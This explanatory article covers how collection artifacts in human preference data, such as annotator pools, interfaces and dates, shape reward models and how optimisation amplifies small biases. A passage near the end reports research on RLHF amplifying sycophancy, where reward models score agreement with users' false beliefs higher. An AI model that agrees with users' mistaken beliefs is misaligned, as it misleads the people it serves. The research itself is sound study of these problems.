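# Collection artifacts in human preference data and how reward models learn them

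## What is preference data, and what counts as a collection artifact?

Preference data are records of people choosing between responses to the same prompt. Companies and researchers use them to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A first model learns to predict the human choices by giving each response a score. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

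Specific people, paid or unpaid, make the choices in preference data by comparing responses from whichever models, on whichever interface, were in use at the time. Any of these circumstances can produce collection artifacts, which are regularities in the data that have little to do with what future users want. Researchers in genomics and hospital imaging have dealt for longer with a closely related problem, called batch effects, and their methods are the obvious ones to try on preference data.

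### From a choice to a score

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of rated conversations from which such pairs can be derived. Someone asked a chatbot whether it knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so correctness is the likely reason, but the preferred answer was also longer and more cautious, and the pair does not show which of these qualities influenced the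 choice.

Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, eight-point scales without ties, and ratings of single responses that developers later convert into pairs. Most of this detail disappears before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave workers a graded scale, dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference, and treated the rest as binary choices, regardless of strength.

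A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. To train it they need some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

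Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and A ≻ B means that a person prefers A to B. The score of A as a response to x is r(x, A), and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the sum, over all pairs, of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). If the chosen response leads by d points, the gradient of that pair's term with respect to the score difference is 1 − σ(d). This is 0.12 when the chosen response is two points ahead and 0.88 when it is two points behind, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly pushes the scores harder than one it ranks correctly.

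The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues also work through the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the response's features. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, and a feature on which the two never differ gets no weight from the data. The formula has no symbol for the annotator, the screen or the date. It uses one scoring function r for everybody, so any effect they had on the choices ends up either in r or in the noise.

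Developers use the finished score in two main ways. They can train the language model against it, by maximising

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y from the language model π. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from its starting version π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the language model can drift towards text on which the reward model happens to err. The simpler use is selection, or rejection sampling: the language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly kept the best of 16. (A third approach, direct preference optimization, fits the language model to the pairs with no separate reward model, which does nothing to change the pairs.)

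Bai and colleagues trusted their scores to predict how often people would prefer one model to another, but only within the range they had tested and only if their crowdworkers represented those people well.

### Where collection acts on the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three steps and write it as a product of probabilities. In the notation used above it is

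Pr(x) · Pr(A, B | x) · Pr(choice | x, A, B)

Collecting preference data involves drawing a prompt, generating two responses to it, and having someone label the pair. The prompt source affects the first step, the response models affect the second, and the annotators and their interface affect the third, but in real collections these influences can also extend to other steps.

In most of the public datasets, annotators write the prompts, so a change in the annotator pool (the people who gave the labels, as recruited, paid and instructed) changes the questions as well as the judgements. Instructions also shape the prompts. PRISM's participants were asked to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Part of the work for HH-RLHF was red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful output. Red-teaming made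 up about half of the comparisons in the first tranche of data, under 4% in the second and none in the third. Lambert also raises the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

The language models that write the responses, called response models, determine what annotators can choose between. PRISM took its opening responses independently from 21 models. Community Alignment, a later dataset, gave annotators the same instruction to talk about their values, but had a single model write several responses at once to "represent diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that paired responses differ more in tone and in whether the model engages at all in PRISM, and more in content in Community Alignment. The interface also affects the responses. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within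 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. They also had the best-rated model of the opening turn write all later responses, so one label determined where those responses came from. Earlier labels also affected which responses were shown later in HH-RLHF, where a reward model trained on the first tranche selected the responses that workers saw in the second.

A preference label depends on the annotator's taste, the wording of the question and the available options. It can also depend on the date, even when none of these changes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024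 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise held among voters whom the researchers could follow over time, and after controlling for the kind of prompt. Yet among decisive votes, those for one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. That is fairly reassuring for a reward model trained only on decisive votes, although stricter voters also change which comparisons end in a decisive vote.

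### Batches, artifacts and shortcuts

A batch is a set of preference pairs that share an annotator pool, interface, prompt source, set of response models or collection period. For example, Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers a batch each week for about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early deliveries because of quality problems. A whole dataset can also be one batch when a developer pools it with others. The same pairs can belong to several batches at once, such as one defined by month and another by annotator pool.

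A collection artifact is a regularity in preference data that comes from how a batch was collected and not from what the intended users prefer. For example, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 preferences that, according to its dataset card, were inferred from Reddit votes on pairs of comments under the same post. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so raw vote counts would favor them. The makers therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. This addresses the head start, but it also means that the earlier comment never wins, so wording typical of later comments, such as a reference to what others have already answered, could come to predict success. The filter also doesn't remove herding, in which a comment's high public score attracts further votes.

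In genomics and imaging, a batch effect is a difference between groups of measurements caused by how they were made. Suppose a laboratory processes half of its tissue samples in March and the other half in June with a new reagent, and the June readings come out higher although the tissue is the same. The Arena votes are about as close to this as preference data get. In the fourteen frozen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, "both are bad" went from 15.5% of votes in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Unlike a batch effect, a collection artifact can be the same in every batch, in which case comparing batches will not reveal it.

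Confounding means that two variables change together, so we can't tell from the data which of them caused a difference. In HH-RLHF, for example, the response models improved from one tranche to the next while red-teaming declined. Bai and colleagues also caution that the crowdworkers changed during the project and probably got better at the task. If crowdworkers preferred direct answers more strongly in the last tranche than in the first, any of these changes could be the cause.

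A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason for the preference. In the South African example, the stock phrase that opens GPT-4's answer, "As of my last update", may be a shortcut. If GPT-4 wins many comparisons because it gets more facts right, the phrase will also predict winning, and a reward model can improve its predictions by giving higher scores to answers that contain it, without learning any facts about presidents. Movva and colleagues note in a footnote that a model can learn a feature that does not cause the preference.

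### Whose preferences?

A pattern in preference data can be called an artifact only in relation to the product's intended users. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group wants a reply that speaks to their faith, and the other wants a secular one. Labels from the secular group alone would correctly record that group's preference. They would be fine for a product meant only for that group, but for a product meant for both, the lean towards secular replies would be an artifact of recruitment, even though every annotator answered honestly.

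In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Whether the remaining 37% contains mistakes depends on what the labels were for, and Bai and colleagues had deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Much of the disagreement would be error if the labels were supposed to follow a company rulebook, but some of it may be worth recording if they were supposed to capture the public's tastes. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Statistics cannot settle that choice, and a method that removes differences between batches will remove honest disagreement as readily as the effects of a faulty button unless someone has first specified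 which differences are errors.

### The public datasets

Most of the evidence on collection artifacts comes from a handful of public datasets. Several come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made 33,000 conversations public. The log that Chen and colleagues used, released in August 2024, has far more votes but no text, so it is useful for studying voters but can't be used to train a reward model. LMArena (2025) then published Arena 140K, which contains 135,634 votes on 53 models according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026).

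| Dataset | Who labelled | Interface | Whose prompts | Response models | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, plus workers hired on Upwork | Chat with two responses per turn; pick the more helpful or, in red-teaming, the more harmful | The workers' own | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters, in three tranches | Published April 2022 |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific, born in 75 countries | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with the number hidden; up to four responses, later two | The participants' own, in three types of conversation | 21 models, limited to 50 words | 22 November to 22 December 2023 |
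| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Pick the best of four | Preset prompts and the annotators' own | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| Arena 33K | Website visitors | Two unnamed models side by side, then a vote | The visitors' own | From a pool of about 22 models | The three months before 20 July 2023 |
| Arena vote log | Website visitors | The same, with four buttons | The visitors' own (text not released) | About 129 models | April 2023 to August 2024 |
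| Arena 140K | Website visitors | The same; from 27 May, further votes within one session | The visitors' own | 53 models | 17 April to 25 July 2025 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Public up and down votes on comments | Posts in 18 Reddit forums | None: people wrote the responses | Posts from before 2023 |

The datasets in the table usually differ in several ways at once. HH-RLHF and PRISM, for example, differ in annotators, scale, instructions, response models and year. So when the labels in two of these datasets conflict, as Movva and colleagues found on several features, the conflict can't be attributed to a single column. Community Alignment comes closer to a controlled comparison with PRISM because it reused PRISM's instruction, but it also recruited different people and generated the responses in another way. Conditions vary even within Arena 140K. The new interface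 arrived partway through, and from then on the winning answer of one vote could become the context for the next pair of models, so the earlier and later votes differ in interface as well as date.

The effects of annotators and prompts are especially hard to separate. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so judgments from different annotators are nearly always about different prompts. Community Alignment is the exception, with at least ten people judging the same set of responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

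## How can a collection difference enter a model that only compares two responses?

Suppose that one batch of preference pairs came from generous annotators, who think every response is two points better than other people would. A constant shift like this would be obvious in the tissue readings of a genomics laboratory, but it leaves no trace in preference pairs. If b is the annotators' generosity and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry model is

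[ r(x, y₁) + b ] − [ r(x, y₂) + b ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The same person judges both responses, so b appears in both scores and cancels. A generous annotator picks y₁ exactly as often as a strict one with the same tastes, so no number of labels would let anyone estimate b.

Anything that depends only on the prompt also cancels, such as its topic, its difficulty or the month it was written. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which treats reward modelling as a causal inference problem. Rising standards among Chatbot Arena's voters would also cancel if they applied equally to both answers, which fits the flat trend in decisive votes.

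The cancellation depends on one person comparing two responses to the same prompt. If two people each rate one response and a developer turns the ratings into a pair, each rater's generosity affects only one side, so it doesn't cancel. A habit of picking the left-hand answer also favours one side and doesn't cancel. A model trained to predict ratings directly will learn the raters' generosity too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that squared error on ratings penalises any offset that departs from the raters' average for the prompt, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for every offset.

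### Where the offset still matters

The offset is harmless in the two main uses of a reward model. Picking the best of 16 responses only compares responses to the same prompt, which all share the same offset. Training a language model against the score is also safe in principle. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal language model under the KL-penalised objective.

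Problems begin when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response in a large dataset that scores above a threshold. Training on pairs doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's, so the threshold can be strict for some prompts and lax for others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 26–35% in the other. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46–60% for five of the six models. The two datasets have different raters, response sources and rating rules, so the jump may partly reflect better responses. But on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variance in the models' scores, while the human ratings of the same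 responses hardly differed from prompt to prompt.

Trying to repair this by subtracting each prompt's average score made the selection worse. On HelpSteer, where human ratings differ between prompts, the helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained only on pairs. So the offsets in those three models carried some useful information even though the training loss did not require any, perhaps because the underlying language model could already partly predict which prompts attract good answers.

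Offsets also cause problems when developers train several reward models and use the lowest or median score as a cautious estimate. Each model can learn a different offset for the same prompt. If one model's scores are all far below the others', the minimum is always that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

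### What does not cancel

Now let the annotators in batch k care about some feature f of the response. For formatting, f could be 1 if the response has headings and bullet points and 0 if it is plain text. Their score for a response is

u_k(x, y) = r(x, y) + b_k + c(x) + s_k · f(x, y)

where b_k is the batch's offset, c(x) is the prompt's offset and s_k is the weight that these annotators give to the feature. Subtracting the scores of two responses leaves

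r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + s_k · [ f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂) ]

Both offsets cancel, but s_k remains whenever the two responses differ in the feature. If s_k varies across batches, it is a batch-specific slope.

The prompt can also affect the choice between two responses by changing how much a property of the responses is valued. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in a short story. They argue that prompts rarely have a purely additive effect. A reward model therefore needs to read the prompt, and in doing so it can also detect where the prompt came from.

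Carelessness also changes slopes. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey describes a common model that multiplies the score difference by the annotator's reliability. Halving the reliability halves every slope, so a careless batch has the same ranking of responses as a careful one but weaker preferences.

A collection difference can still reach the score in three ways. First, a feature may happen to correlate with winning in one batch, even if no annotator there cares about it. Second, the slope, or how strongly a feature affects the score, may differ between batches, and the model may infer the batch from the prompt and apply the matching slope. Third, the slopes may differ between batches that look alike, in which case the model learns a compromise.

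### A feature that happens to go with winning

GPT-4's answer about South Africa includes the stock phrase "As of my last update". If GPT-4 opens every answer with this phrase, no other model uses it, and GPT-4 wins 70% of its comparisons because it is more accurate, a reward model that can't check the facts will give the phrase a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even if the annotators never noticed it.

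Length works the same way. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also prove that training can't always determine whether an artifact influences the label. Let quality be S and the artifact be A, with the chance of winning equal to σ(β_s·S + β_a·A). If A always equals S, only the sum β_s + β_a affects the predictions, so a model that puts all the weight on quality fits the data as well as one that puts it all on the artifact.

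Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation can still do a lot of damage to a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on samples in which the two qualities had different correlations, without showing the models either score.

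| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The third row is the realistic case because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Accuracy on familiar data barely falls from the top of the table to the bottom, so a developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the same batch would hardly notice the problem.

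A collection difference cannot enter this way when one response model writes both answers in the same house style, because the style adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels in the comparison.

### Two pools with opposite tastes

Suppose two annotator pools differ only in their preference for formatting. When a formatted and a plain answer are otherwise equally good, pool A picks the formatted one 73% of the time (log-odds of +1), while pool B picks it 27% of the time (log-odds of −1). A developer trains one reward model on their combined labels.

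If the pools contribute equally and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them, the formatted answer wins half of the comparisons and the model learns a slope of 0. It predicts that people are indifferent to formatting, although nobody in either pool is. If pool A supplies 80% of the labels, the share of wins is

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

and the slope is log(0.639/0.361), or about +0.57. This is close to the weighted average of the two slopes, 0.6, but not equal to it, because training averages probabilities and not log-odds.

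The gap between the learned slope and the average of the pools' slopes grows when one pool has a strong preference. If pool B's log-odds of picking the formatted answer were −3 instead of −1, it would pick that answer only 5% of the time. The average of the slopes would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, but the learned slope would drop only to 0.38. Even if pool B never picked a formatted answer, which is the most it could do to lower the learned slope, that slope would still be 0.34.

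Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the day. With unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and no restrictions on the scoring function, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. If 20% of customers need the information badly and 80% would slightly prefer something else, the information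 wins 20% of its comparisons, however badly the 20% need it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that Borda count tends to favour compromise responses that no group strongly objects to over responses that divide people.

Now return to the equal mixture and suppose that the prompts do differ. Pool A may ask more about programming and pool B more about relationships, so that a guess based on the prompt identifies the right pool 90% of the time. Among prompts that look like pool A's, the formatted answer wins

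0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685

of the comparisons, and the best slope is about +0.78. For prompts that look like pool B's it is −0.78. The reward model never receives a label that says which pool a pair came from, and it doesn't need one. It only has to learn that formatting is worth more in answers to some prompts than to others, which is exactly the kind of thing we want it to learn about summaries and short stories.

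### What a new user gets

A new user belongs to neither pool, but the reward model still treats the user's prompt like those from the pool it most resembles. If someone asks a programming question and dislikes formatting as much as pool B does, the model still applies a slope of +0.78. It predicts that this person would choose the formatted answer 68% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. If the prompt resembles both pools equally, the ideal slope is 0. If the prompt is unlike anything in training, the calculation doesn't determine the slope, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

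Whether this is a mistake depends on why the pools differ. If code blocks and lists improve answers to programming questions no matter who asks, the model has learned something true about those questions. If pool A just happens to contain programmers who like formatting, the model has treated their taste as a property of the topic. The labels are the same in both cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors, who ask about niche medical topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A patient who asks the same question may then get an answer meant for a doctor.

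Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested an extreme case with HH-RLHF, where workers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness in red-teaming. Siththaranjan's group had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, helpfulness in red-teaming and harmlessness on ordinary requests, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how closely prompt type matched the labeller's objective. They gave the reward models the objective as an explicit input, which models usually don't get. When prompt type and objective matched perfectly in training, all three architectures they tried did well on new examples of the familiar combinations but scored just under 55% on the unfamiliar ones, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations rose as the match in the training data became looser. The experiment shows how little a model learns about combinations absent from its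 training data, but not how people would have judged those pairs, because the extra labels are synthetic.

### When batch information lowers the training loss

A reward model has no reason to pick up the batch unless doing so improves its predictions. The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Consider only the pairs in which one response is formatted and the other is not, with the two pools mixed equally:

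- without any information about the pool, the lowest possible loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss;
- with prompts that identify the pool 90% of the time, it is 0.623;
- with prompts that always identify the pool, it is 0.582.

A collection difference can enter the model only if the batch helps to predict the choice after the model has taken the intended features into account. The largest possible reduction in expected log loss is the conditional mutual information between the choice and the clue to the batch, given those features. It is zero if all batches have the same slopes, if the responses in a pair never differ in the relevant feature, or if the prompt contains no clue. Recognising the batch does not help on its own, because a score that depends only on the batch is the same for both responses and cancels when they are compared.

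Knowing which pool a comparison came from can lower the loss even when both pools prefer the same answer. Suppose that both like formatting, one with a slope of 1.5 and the other with 0.5. Perfect knowledge of the pool then lowers the loss by about 0.024, compared with 0.111 when the pools have opposite tastes. Accuracy doesn't improve, because the formatted answer is the better guess in both pools. A developer who watches only accuracy would therefore see no benefit from batch information, but training would still push the model to use it.

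These figures apply only to pairs that differ in formatting. If one pair in ten does, the saving over the whole dataset is a tenth as large, and the model may benefit more from learning other things first. When the condition is met, batch information is useful, but a particular network may still fail to find it.

The stock phrase in the earlier example lowers the loss for a slightly different reason. It greatly helps a model that judges facts badly but would add nothing for one that judged them perfectly. The same feature can therefore be a useful shortcut for a small reward model and nearly useless for a better one.

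### Why more of the same data does not help

More labels make an estimate more precise, but they don't change the quantity being estimated. With 100 pairs that differ in formatting, on prompts like pool A's, the slope of +0.78 has a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.02 and the slope is still +0.78.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about annotators who work under stress. They have no direct evidence that stress changes preference labels and present the idea as a hypothesis to test, but the arithmetic applies to any shared influence. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators whose probability of choosing a certain kind of response is higher by δ, the overall probability rises by f·δ, however many labels are collected. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative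 than their number suggests. In one illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation for preference annotators, so the example shows only how much a modest correlation could matter.

There is also a formal bound. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, prove that

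error on new data ≤ error on training data's source + (K/2) · W

where W measures the distance between the two sets of prompts and responses, and K limits how quickly the score can change from one text to another. Further labels from the same source can reduce the first term and do nothing to the second. The theorem assumes that a single true reward applies in both places, so the situation is worse if the new users also have different tastes.

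More data does help in one case, when an artifact and a real quality are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Some pairs then separate the two, and enough of these pairs would eventually reveal which one matters, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say about their own UltraFeedback experiment. This can take a very large dataset because most pairs contribute almost nothing to the answer. A small number of pairs chosen to break the correlation would help far more.

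Training several reward models on the same labels and combining them doesn't help much either, because all the models share a slope that comes from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors that differed between models, but not of errors that all the models shared.

### How optimisation enlarges a small slope

A slope of 0.57 sounds harmless. It means that people chose the formatted answer 64% of the time, and a language model that formatted 64% of its answers would be a fair reflection of the labels. But developers don't usually sample answers in proportion to how often people choose them. The language model that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response the probability

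π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

where π_ref is the starting model and τ is the price of moving away from it. For two answers that differ only in formatting, training therefore multiplies the odds of the formatted one by exp(s/τ), where s is the slope. Suppose the starting model writes the two versions equally often. With τ = 1, a slope of 0.57 brings the formatted share to 64%, the same as in the labels. With τ = 0.5 the share is 76%. With τ = 0.1 the odds rise to about 300 to 1, and the model formats 99.7% of its answers.

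Much smaller slopes are amplified too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift in the labels from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score difference. With τ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds by 3.3, so an even split becomes 77% to 23%. A three-point difference between two annotator pools would be easy to overlook in the data, even though users would almost certainly notice the resulting 27-point difference in the finished model.

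Selection has a similar effect. Suppose half of the candidates are formatted, the slope is 0.57, and everything else about the responses makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates is then formatted about 74% of the time. Their small advantage makes formatted responses overrepresented among the highest scores, and taking more candidates increases the imbalance.

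Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under weak optimisation, any trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with the score among the starting model's own responses. The size of the change also depends on how much those responses vary in the trait. If the starting model formats almost none of its answers, weak optimisation will add little formatting. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extreme scores can dominate, so the trait may become less common instead.

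They tested the prediction on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had another language model generate N responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for amplification, though it doesn't show how the reward models came to score agreement higher.

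One possible source is letting the person who wrote a prompt judge the answers, a practice Lambert also questions. If that person holds a misconception, an answer that repeats it may look correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would make reward models less sycophantic.

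## Do different annotator pools teach different preferences?

The two pools with opposite tastes in formatting were hypothetical. To measure how much real pools differ, researchers need different people to judge the same prompts and responses, but few preference datasets are collected that way. The studies that come closest find real but modest differences between groups of annotators and larger differences between individuals.

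### Learning the writer instead of the task

The concern that models learn their annotators predates ChatGPT. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for training models to answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. A few crowdworkers had written most of the examples in each dataset. The researchers trained BERT, a language model of the time, with and without a code identifying the worker who wrote each example. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions by 84 workers) and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI (about 400,000 sentence pairs). The gain on CommonsenseQA was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

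BERT could often recognise the workers without the code. Its F1 scores for the five most productive workers on CommonsenseQA were 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. The scores on MNLI were below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from workers who were not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The other two datasets showed both gains and losses. The new workers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved 10–30% of a worker's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets and hardly changed on MNLI. This suggests that on the smaller datasets, much of the model's difficulty came from unfamiliarity with the writer.

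These workers wrote the questions and, on OpenBookQA, the wrong answers, so their habits of phrasing could reveal the correct answer. Preference annotators don't write the responses, and they write the prompts only in some datasets. A prompt may still reveal who wrote it, but that helps a reward model only if the writer's slopes differ from other people's. We therefore can't use the accuracy losses on OpenBookQA to estimate those of reward models.

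Prompts vary with the people who write them. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some traits, such as age and region of birth, helped predict the topic, although every topic attracted a wide mix of people. Comparing two groups' choices in PRISM is therefore partly a comparison of the topics they discussed.

PRISM's participants all answered the same questionnaire beforehand, which avoids this problem. They rated how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average scores were 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People apparently agree about the first three qualities but hardly at all about the last. But these answers correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people gave after real conversations,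 so they are a poor substitute for observed choices.

### How much individual annotators differ

Community Alignment identifies its annotators by code, and many of them judged enough conversations for researchers to estimate their tastes one by one. Movva and colleagues did this with a random-slopes model, a regression in which each person has their own weight for a feature:

Pr(annotator a prefers A) = σ( α + β_{j,a} · z_j + γ · ℓ ), where β_{j,a} ~ N( β_j, τ_j² )

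Here z_j is how much more of feature j response A has than response B, in standard deviations, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The constants α and γ are the same for all annotators. Each annotator a has a separate slope β_{j,a} for feature j, and these slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. If τ_j is zero, every annotator gives feature j the same weight.

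The researchers first fitted a separate regression for each annotator and then pooled the slopes, taking the uncertainty of each into account. Slopes estimated from a few hundred noisy choices would vary even if all annotators had identical tastes, and pooling separates this sampling error from real differences in taste.

The feature with the greatest variation was whether a response uses paragraphs or bulleted lists. Its average slope was −0.37, meaning that people generally preferred lists, and its spread τ was 0.42. No other feature had a spread above 0.22. Take two responses that are otherwise equally good and equally long, one of them more prose-like by one standard deviation:

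| Annotator | Slope | Chance of choosing the more prose-like response |
|---|---|---|
| One τ below the average | −0.79 | 31% |
| Average | −0.37 | 41% |
| One τ above the average | +0.05 | 51% |
| Two τ above the average | +0.47 | 62% |

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators go against the majority and prefer paragraphs. A normal distribution with the rounded mean (−0.37) and standard deviation (0.42) gives about the same share, with 19% of its area above zero. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between annotators would learn a slope of about −0.36 and apply it to everyone, including people who prefer paragraphs.

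Annotators can vary widely in how strongly they hold a preference and still mostly agree on its direction. The slope for direct, practical suggestions has a mean of 0.39 and a spread of 0.22, so only about 4% of annotators would have a negative slope. The rest differ in how much they like practical suggestions, and a single reward model serves them reasonably well.

The variation doesn't look like carelessness. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and estimated the spreads separately in each, the features ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.77). Slopes learned from up to 16 of a person's conversations also improved predictions for that person's other conversations. The improvement was small, at most 1.1% in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks outcomes, but the researchers had personalised only the slope for paragraphs and lists.

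Some of the apparent taste may still come from the prompts. Annotators in Community Alignment wrote some of their own prompts, and the regression controls for length but not for topic. An annotator who mostly asks for travel itineraries could therefore appear to prefer lists in general.

### Training on one group at a time

Movva and colleagues also tested whether slopes differed between demographic groups. The slope for paragraphs and lists varied with age, education and gender, and the slope for environmental sustainability varied with country and politics. They report the statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be significant. They kept only English prompts, so the comparison between countries leaves out most of what people wrote in French, Italian or Portuguese.

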